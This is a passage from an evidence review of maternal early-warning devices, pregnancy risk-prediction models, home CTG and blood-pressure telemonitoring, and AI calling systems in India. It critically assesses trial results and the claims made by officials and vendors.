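Vousden and colleagues attribute a fall in emergency hysterectomies to the device, with an adjusted odds ratio of 0.21 (0.07 to 0.66). This estimate deserves little confidence because the unadjusted rate barely changed and the statistical model they had originally planned to use gave an odds ratio of 0.87 (0.50 to 1.52). They had replaced that model with one that gave more stable results.

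Some individual areas saw large improvements. *CRADLE 5* (Ridout, Singh and colleagues, 2023) reports 63% fewer maternal deaths and 44% less eclampsia after the device was introduced in a city in Sierra Leone, apparently Freetown. The authorities decided to expand its use partly because of this result. The city may have had the most to gain because it started with the highest rate of harm, but its result was also the best of ten, so luck probably contributed. A further stepped-wedge trial, *CRADLE-5*, is designed to evaluate the national expansion.

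In Gokak, India, by contrast, referrals to larger hospitals rose 16-fold. Severe anaemia is common there and may raise the shock index in women who have no symptoms, so the device probably caused many unnecessary referrals. An alert limit that works in one population can therefore produce too many referrals in another.

The response to a red light also depended on what treatment the clinic could provide. Only about a quarter of facilities could give a blood transfusion, and about a quarter had no magnesium sulphate. In 45% of the women with eclampsia, the first seizure happened outside any health facility, so a device on a ward often could not have warned of it.

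### Measuring the bleeding itself

E-MOTIVE, a more successful trial published in 2023, used a much simpler warning. It randomised 80 hospitals in Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Tanzania, with about 210,000 vaginal births. Midwives placed a plastic drape with volume markings under each woman to measure her blood loss instead of guessing it. Once she had lost a set amount, they gave several treatments together, including womb massage, drugs to contract the womb and tranexamic acid, which helps blood to clot.

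At these hospitals, 1.6% of women had severe bleeding, had surgery for bleeding or died from it, compared with 4.3% at hospitals with usual care. Nearly all of the difference was in severe bleeding, and there were too few deaths to show clearly whether the death rate differed. Staff detected 93% of haemorrhages with the drape and 51% without it. They gave the full set of treatments to 91% of women with a haemorrhage, compared with 19% at the usual-care hospitals.

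The trial cannot show whether the drape or the treatment mattered more, just as CRADLE-3 could not separate the effect of the light from that of the training. But it gives good reason to think that the drape and treatment together work for haemorrhage. This approach also avoids the trigger tool's main weakness, because staff do not have to wait for the woman's pulse or blood pressure to change. The trial did not involve AI. A hospital considering software to detect haemorrhage should probably first make sure that its staff measure blood loss and have a treatment plan ready.

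### A warning chart in Ethiopia

Tessema, Tadese and colleagues (2026), in *Maternal early warning system (MEWS) model*, report another apparent success, this time with a colour-coded paper chart. They compared two Ethiopian hospitals that used the chart with two that did not. Severe outcomes affected 6 of 564 women in the hospitals with the chart and 30 of 567 in those without it. Physicians in the hospitals with the chart also examined women 23 minutes sooner after a warning sign.

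The comparison is poor, however. The hospitals were not randomised, and 34% of the women without the chart were on a high-risk ward, compared with 9% of those with it. Of the 30 severe outcomes in the comparison group, 18 were anaemia, which closer observation is unlikely to prevent during a hospital stay. Staff at the hospitals with the chart also checked most women every half hour, while 41% of the other women had one check per shift. Any benefit could have come from the extra checks.

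The paper's numbers are a more serious problem. It gives an adjusted risk ratio of 0.85, although the raw counts imply about 0.20. In its tables, every count for the comparison group is a multiple of three, and all but two of the counts for the other group are even. Independent records of more than 1,100 women would not produce this pattern by chance. It could arise if each woman's record appeared two or three times in the data. The paper does not explain the pattern, and until the researchers do, the study should carry almost no weight.

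### Risk scores

Vital signs change only once a complication has begun. A risk score is meant to warn earlier by combining a woman's history, test results and current readings. Most published scores have been tested only on stored records. These tests show whether a score predicts a complication, but not whether anyone can use the prediction to prevent it.

HealthDay's *Machine Learning Model Accurately Predicts Pregnant Women at Risk for Preeclampsia* (2026) reports on a model from Weill Cornell Medicine in New York, developed and tested on the records of 58,839 pregnancies. The model updates a woman's short-term risk of pre-eclampsia as new results arrive. At 34 weeks, its AUC was between 0.81 and 0.83 on women whose data had not been used to train it, which is good. But only about one in 20 of the women it flagged at 36 weeks developed pre-eclampsia, as did only one or two in 1,000 of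 those it flagged at 28 weeks.

More than 99.3% of the women the score did not flag stayed free of pre-eclampsia over the period it predicted, mostly because few women develop the condition in any short period. The most informative input was blood pressure, which clinicians already check at every visit. The score might still pick out women who need to be seen again in three days instead of two weeks. To find out, researchers would have to show the score to some clinicians and not others.

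Haemorrhage models are at a similar stage. *Machine Learning Models for Prediction of Maternal Hemorrhage and Transfusion* used data from 228,438 American births from 2002 to 2008, and its best model had an AUC of 0.83. It did not test whether seeing the predictions would change how clinicians treated patients.

*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial to Predict Postpartum Hemorrhage*, a registry entry on CenterWatch, describes a trial at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee that plans to randomise 10,000 women on admission. All of them get the usual rating of low, medium or high risk. For the intervention group, clinicians also see a percentage risk that a statistical model calculates from 21 factors and updates during labour. If it exceeds 3%, they see a message recommending steps such as giving tranexamic acid before any bleeding starts, but they can ignore it. The trial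 began in January 2025 and should finish in July 2027.

The Vanderbilt trial will provide much better evidence than another accuracy study, but the same staff will treat both groups, as in INFANT, and may start giving preventive drugs more freely to everyone. If severe haemorrhage is as common at Vanderbilt as at Michigan, two groups of 5,000 would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about 40%, so the trial could easily miss a smaller benefit.

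The score also comes with treatment advice, so a good result would not show that the model was needed. A simple reminder about preventive drugs for every woman with a high-risk rating might work as well, but the trial has no group that gets one. Of 100 women exactly at the 3% risk threshold, 97 would not have had a haemorrhage, so the recommended drugs have to be safe enough to give to all 100.

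## Monitoring at home during pregnancy and after birth

Telemonitoring now lets some women with complicated pregnancies avoid weeks in hospital by taking their own readings at home and sending them to clinicians. Dutch hospitals have offered an alternative to admission since 1990, at first by sending a midwife or nurse to the woman's home every day, according to *Home-Based Monitoring and Telemonitoring of Complicated Pregnancies*. With telemonitoring, the woman puts on the CTG sensors herself, and no clinician is in the room to move a slipped belt, notice that she looks ill or start treatment.

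### Who reads the recordings

*Home telemonitoring versus hospital care in complicated pregnancies in the Netherlands* (Bekker, Koster and colleagues, 2023) describes a fairly cautious version of home monitoring, tested in the HoTeL trial. Each woman recorded a CTG once a day at a set time, so that staff could assess it live over the internet. She measured her blood pressure up to three times a day if her condition required it. A midwife phoned her daily to discuss her symptoms and results, and could ask her to come in that day or arrange admission.

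If the daily CTG takes half an hour, it covers about 2% of the day. Women in the trial's hospital group also had daily monitoring, so the main advantage of staying in hospital was being close to help. HoTeL took only women who lived within 30 minutes of a hospital. *The HOME (home monitoring of high-risk pregnancies) study* (Waldum, Pay and colleagues, 2025) describes a Norwegian study that allows up to an hour. If a caesarean takes 30 minutes from decision to birth, a baby whose mother lives an hour away will be born at least 90 minutes after she sets out.

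At night, these services depend largely on the woman noticing a problem and phoning. The Norwegian hospitals give her instructions for reaching them at any hour. Their app asks about symptoms such as headache, disturbed vision and changes in the baby's movements, and tells her to contact the hospital if her answers or readings are worrying. But only hospital staff can see her CTG, so an abnormal tracing goes unnoticed until one of them looks at it.

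Other services review recordings later. Le Vance, Adeoye and colleagues (2026), in *Remote home cardiotocography*, report average delays of 30 seconds to 33 minutes in sending stored recordings, and up to two hours in one early study, mostly at weekends. The recording may then wait for someone to read it. If a woman measures a blood pressure of 165/112 at 10 pm and the staff who review readings start at 8 am, nobody will see this possible emergency for ten hours. An automatic message telling her to repeat the measurement and phone the hospital could remove most of that delay, if she reads and acts on it.

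A missing reading is harder to interpret. The woman may be well and busy, her internet connection may have failed, or she may have had a seizure. HoTeL's daily call would normally reveal a missing recording the same day, but the trial report does not describe what staff did if a woman didn't answer the phone either. A service needs a rule for this, with a deadline for trying again, a relative or neighbour to call, and a time when someone goes to the house. The deadline should be shorter for a woman with pre-eclampsia than for one sending readings as a precaution.

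Technical failures also have more serious consequences at home. In the studies that Le Vance and colleagues reviewed, between 1% and 16% of transmissions failed, and clinicians could interpret between 74% and 100% of recordings. Those rates are hard to compare because one study accepted a recording if 40% of it arrived, while another required 70%.

*Home-telemonitoring of fetal and maternal condition in complicated pregnancies* followed 210 women whom a hospital in Utrecht monitored at home between 2017 and 2023, with staff reviewing the readings live. About three-quarters of the women made at least one unplanned hospital visit. There were 335 such visits in 2,789 days of monitoring, or about one every eight days.

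| Reason for the visit | Share of visits |
|---|---|
| CTG that staff could not interpret | 34.3% |
| Symptoms of pre-eclampsia, ruptured membranes or bleeding | 27.5% |
| Worrying CTG | 13.4% |
| Baby moving less | 6.3% |

About 115 visits were for unreadable recordings and about 45 for worrying ones. On a ward, a midwife could often have fixed an unreadable recording by moving the sensor.

The hospital readmitted 81 of the 210 women, almost four in ten, so home monitoring needs a hospital with staff and beds ready. Seven recordings led to an emergency caesarean within 24 hours. No baby died in the womb during home monitoring. Five newborns died, but the researchers attributed none of these deaths to the monitoring. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether any baby would have done better or worse in hospital.

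### What "non-inferior" means for home CTG

Le Vance and colleagues found 39 studies of home CTG before labour, with 7,240 participants. Seven were reports of randomised trials, but two described the same women, so there were six trials. The trials compared home CTG with either hospital admission or outpatient visits, and in some of them a midwife did the recording at the woman's home. None of the 39 studies took place in a low- or middle-income country.

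The review combined the trials' results for 16 outcomes and found no clear difference in any of them. These four matter most for safety:

| Outcome | Women | Risk ratio, home against usual care (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Death of the baby before or soon after birth | 351 | 1.97 (0.37 to 10.58) |
| Emergency caesarean | 407 | 1.08 (0.67 to 1.73) |
| Admission to neonatal intensive care | 351 | 0.82 (0.56 to 1.21) |
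| Apgar score below 7 at five minutes | 1,392 | 0.84 (0.63 to 1.12) |

Le Vance and colleagues conclude that home CTG was "non-inferior" to conventional care. To show non-inferiority in a trial, researchers decide in advance how much worse a new treatment could be and still be acceptable, then show that the plausible range of results stays within that margin. The review's methods include no such margin. Le Vance and colleagues found that the differences were not statistically significant, which can also happen when a study is too small to detect a serious harm.

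The published rates imply four deaths with home monitoring and two with usual care, a ratio of 1.97. The interval around that ratio is compatible with anything from a reduction of almost two-thirds to a tenfold increase, so the result doesn't show that home monitoring is either harmful or non-inferior on this outcome. If 1% of babies in such pregnancies die, researchers would need about 6,200 women in each group for an 80% chance of ruling out a rise to 1.5%. The review rates the certainty of the evidence as low or very low for every outcome.

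An earlier review, *Effectiveness of Remote Fetal Monitoring on Maternal-Fetal Outcomes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023), was more favourable. It found a third less neonatal asphyxia with remote monitoring (risk ratio 0.66, 0.45 to 0.97). But one of the five trials behind that figure studied women in labour in hospital, who wore a wireless monitor so they could walk about. Another gave low-risk women a handheld Doppler device and fewer clinic appointments. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of sending a high-risk woman home with a CTG.

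### The Dutch trial

HoTeL is the most relevant trial because it randomised women who would otherwise have been in hospital. It ran in six hospitals between 2016 and 2019. Most of the women had pre-eclampsia, ruptured membranes or a poorly growing baby. The main outcome combined deaths, serious maternal complications, signs of oxygen shortage at birth, intensive care for the baby and caesareans during labour.

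At least one of these occurred for 31 of 100 women at home and 40 of 100 in hospital. After adjustment, the rate was 10.3 percentage points lower at home (95% confidence interval from 22.4 points lower to 2.2 points higher). The upper limit was below the 10-point margin Bekker and colleagues had set, so the trial, unlike the review, met its own definition of non-inferiority.

That margin was generous, though, because the researchers expected the combined outcome in 20% of women and would have accepted a rise to 30%. They had planned to enrol 416 women but stopped after an interim analysis of 200, without having set a stopping rule in advance. Trials that stop early because the results look good tend to overestimate the benefit. Recruitment had also been difficult, because nine of the 15 hospitals that first supported the trial withdrew over the income they would lose from empty beds.

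The combined outcome also favors home monitoring more than its separate components do. It occurred in 31 women in the home group and 40 in the hospital group. Adding up the components gives 44 events in the home group and 49 in the hospital group, a much smaller gap, because the events in the home group were concentrated in fewer women.

It matters more that the main outcome counted only caesareans performed during labour, 14 in the home group and 15 in the hospital group. In the trial's cost data, 46% of the home group and 34% of the hospital group had a caesarean of any kind. This difference could be due to chance (p is about 0.08), but counting all caesareans might have removed the apparent advantage of staying at home.

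Three babies died in the home group and one in the hospital group. Le Vance and colleagues suggest this may be because the home group included slightly more babies with abnormalities and more women whose membranes had ruptured early, but the difference was only one woman in each category, so it explains little. Of the three babies in the home group, one had Down's syndrome and had grown poorly, and another's lungs had not developed, so closer monitoring might not have saved either. The third died after the placenta separated early, an emergency in which the time taken to reach hospital could matter. Bekker and colleagues judged that none of the deaths was related to the study.

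The paper concludes that telemonitoring "might be as safe as hospital admission". UMC Utrecht's press release, *Telemonitoring pregnancy at home as safe as in hospital*, omits the "might", but the paper's wording is more reliable. HoTeL reasonably supports offering home monitoring to carefully selected women who live near a hospital. Women monitored at home were more satisfied with their care, and their care before the birth cost an average of €2,774 less.

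The Norwegian study will add evidence on severe complications, but it is not randomised. Most women in its hospital group joined between 2022 and 2024, before home monitoring began there in June 2024. Women who join later go into the home or hospital group depending on whether equipment is available.

### Blood pressure at home

Blood pressure is easier to measure at home than the baby's heart rate, and doctors can treat high blood pressure with drugs. Two large English trials published in 2022, BUMP 1 and BUMP 2, tested home blood pressure monitoring during pregnancy. BUMP 1 enrolled women at higher risk of pre-eclampsia, and BUMP 2 enrolled women who already had high blood pressure.

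Two smaller trials tested home measurement after birth. A Philadelphia trial, published in 2018, compared readings sent by text message with an ordinary clinic appointment. In POP-HT, an Oxford trial published in 2023, women sent in their readings and physicians adjusted the women's drugs remotely.

| Trial | Women | What it mainly measured | Result with home monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| BUMP 1 | 2,441 | Detection: time until a clinic recorded high blood pressure | 104 days, against 106 with usual care; no clear difference |
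| BUMP 2 | 850 | Control: average systolic pressure in clinic before birth | Almost identical |
| Philadelphia | 206 | Access: at least one reading in the first ten days after birth | 92%, against 44% |
| POP-HT | 220 | Treatment: average diastolic pressure nine months after birth | 5.8 mmHg lower |

The BUMP results are disappointing because earlier detection is the main reason to give a pregnant woman a blood pressure cuff. BUMP 1 counted high blood pressure as detected only when a health professional recorded it, not when a woman first got a high reading at home. Some women in the usual-care groups also measured their own blood pressure, which may have hidden a small effect. Even so, the trials give no reason to expect fewer complications from adding home readings to care that already includes regular checks.

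Home monitoring can help more after birth, when women have few appointments. Blood pressure often peaks three to six days after delivery, when most women have already gone home. In the Philadelphia trial's clinic group, only about a third of Black women had a reading in the first ten days, compared with about 70% of other women. Monitoring by text message improved access to care and narrowed this racial gap, with more than 90% of both Black women and other women having a reading in that time.

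There is much less evidence that access prevents complications. A 2023 review by Steele and colleagues cites one non-randomised comparison in which women with home monitoring had fewer unplanned admissions for high blood pressure (adjusted risk ratio 0.12, 95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.96). The interval is compatible with a reduction of anywhere from 4% to 99%. The lower blood pressure seen in the POP-HT trial could protect women's hearts in later life, but the trial was far too small to measure effects on strokes or deaths. It also combined monitoring with better treatment, so monitoring alone may not have produced the benefit.

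None of these blood pressure trials tested an AI alert. Their software compared readings with fixed limits, or clinicians reviewed the numbers, as has long been usual. In almost all the studies reviewed in *Effectiveness of Telemonitoring in Obstetrics* (Lanssens, Vandenberk and colleagues, 2017), a reading outside preset limits led to immediate action. In HoTeL too, midwives assessed the recordings. The evidence on home monitoring therefore mostly concerns sensors, phone calls and treatment, and vendors cannot use it to show that an algorithm protects women or babies.

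### What AI products have shown

Nuvo's INVU belt picks up electrical signals and sounds from the woman's abdomen, and its software separates the baby's heartbeat from hers. The FDA cleared it in 2020 to measure the two heart rates and extended the clearance to contractions in 2021. The clearance covers women carrying one baby from the 32nd week of pregnancy. A clinician still has to interpret the tracing, because the FDA did not clear INVU to predict which babies are in danger.

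The main published studies of INVU, each with about 150 women, found that its measurements agreed closely with those of standard monitors. It could therefore plausibly replace a CTG belt, but this agreement does not show that using either device at home prevents harm. No trial appears to have compared stillbirths, newborn complications or emergency visits with and without INVU. Its maker, Nuvo, filed for bankruptcy protection in August 2024, so a hospital considering INVU would also need to know who will maintain it.

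Some products come with much larger claims. *Safe Pregnancies for 3 Million Women*, a page from the Indian government's policy institute, NITI Aayog, credits a portable monitoring kit from Tamil Nadu with supporting more than 3 million women and reports a 10% fall in maternal mortality where the kit is used. NITI Aayog says on the page that it does not validate what companies submit.

Neither figure is convincing. Maternal mortality in India fell nationally from 97 to 87 deaths per 100,000 live births between 2018–20 and 2022–24, which is also about 10%, so a region could report the same fall without the product. The company counts 7,320 high-risk pregnancies among its 3 million women, or about one in 400. A screening programme would normally find far more, so either most of the women had very little monitoring or the two numbers measure different things.

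### The claim from Shahdol

In November 2026, officials in Shahdol, a largely tribal district in the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh, reported that maternal deaths from January to November had fallen by 52.8% compared with the same months of 2025, and infant deaths by 35.8%. IANS credited AI in the headline of its report, *AI-based monitoring helps reduce maternal, infant deaths in MP's Shahdol* (2026). But in the statement it reported, the state's deputy chief minister, Rajendra Shukla, attributed the improvement to regular monitoring of high-risk pregnancies, advice on nutrition, and timely referral and treatment. He separately praised a new AI calling system named Matru Saathi.

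The Matru Saathi system phones women with high-risk pregnancies and asks about their health. If a woman reports a problem, it sends a WhatsApp message to the local medical officer, who contacts her and arranges care through health workers near her home. The system takes no measurements, so it can miss dangerously high blood pressure in a woman who feels well.

The calls began too late to explain the fall. Naidunia's *शहडोल में AI काॅलिंग साॅफ्टवेयर ‘मातृ साथी’ से उच्च जोखिम गर्भवती महिलाओं*, a Hindi newspaper report, says the scheme began in November 2026, with a first phase from the 9th to the 25th, and a second report in the same newspaper, by Vinod Kumar Shukla (2026), gives the same dates. Those 17 days make up about 5% of the eleven months. If deaths would otherwise have been spread evenly over the period, preventing every death while the system was running could have reduced the total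 by at most about 5%.

Deaths had also halved before the calls started. By early August, DailyGood's *In One of Mp's Most Remote Districts, an Ias Officer's Simple System* had described how Shivam Prajapati, an official in Shahdol, organised regularly updated lists of pregnant women, home visits, phone calls and ambulances booked before the monsoon cut off the roads. The article reported that maternal deaths halved within six months. Prajapati said, "We have not used AI because we wanted to keep the system simple."

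This earlier work is a much more likely cause, and it was also far larger. Health workers phoned all 10,690 women they had identified as high-risk between January and November, and 8,936 of them received treatment. But the evidence for that programme is also weak, because it comes from another before-and-after comparison in a single district.

The reports give percentages without the number of deaths. The smallest numbers that produce a fall of 52.8% are 36 deaths in one year and 17 in the next. A change of that size would be unlikely to be due to chance alone, but it could also reflect an unusually high number of deaths in 2025, or deaths that officials had not yet recorded when they announced the figures before the end of November. Large falls have also occurred elsewhere without any reported use of AI. ETV Bharat (2026) reports that maternal deaths across the state of Rajasthan fell from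 270 in August to October 2025 to 163 in the same months of 2026.

The call records are more useful than the death figures for judging Matru Saathi:

| Stage, 9–25 November | Number |
|---|---|
| Women the system tried to phone | 3,649 |
| Call attempts | 8,707 |
| Calls that connected | 2,108 (24% of attempts) |
| Women reached | 1,669 (46% of women) |
| Cases opened for a health problem | 978 |
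| Cases closed after treatment or advice | 885 (90% of cases) |

The system therefore failed to reach 1,980 women, more than half of those it called. They may have been at work or had no signal, but a seriously ill woman might also not answer. The published accounts do not explain who follows up an unanswered call, although health workers had phoned high-risk women themselves earlier in the year. A similar scheme in Dewas, another district in the state, gives officials a dashboard of call results and overdue follow-ups, according to Naidunia's *एआई पूछेगा मां और बच्चे की सेहत का हाल*. Officials there could at least see which women had not been reached.

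Closing a case also doesn't mean that a complication was prevented. Officials described four women who received care after the calls, including three who had blood transfusions. The calls may well have helped them, but health workers might have found the same problems at the next visit. The system opened about 58 cases a day, and nobody has published how many were new to staff or how long the women waited for treatment.

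Distance limits what any such call can achieve. The Indian Express' *Overwhelmed & understaffed delivery wards, 53 deaths in a year* examined maternal deaths in Sidhi, a district in the same tribal belt, between April 2025 and March 2026. Thirteen of the 53 women died at home and another 13 on the way to care. The referral hospital was about 70 kilometres away, and some families struggled to find a vehicle. An earlier warning could have given some of these women more time, but they would still have needed transport and a hospital able to treat them.
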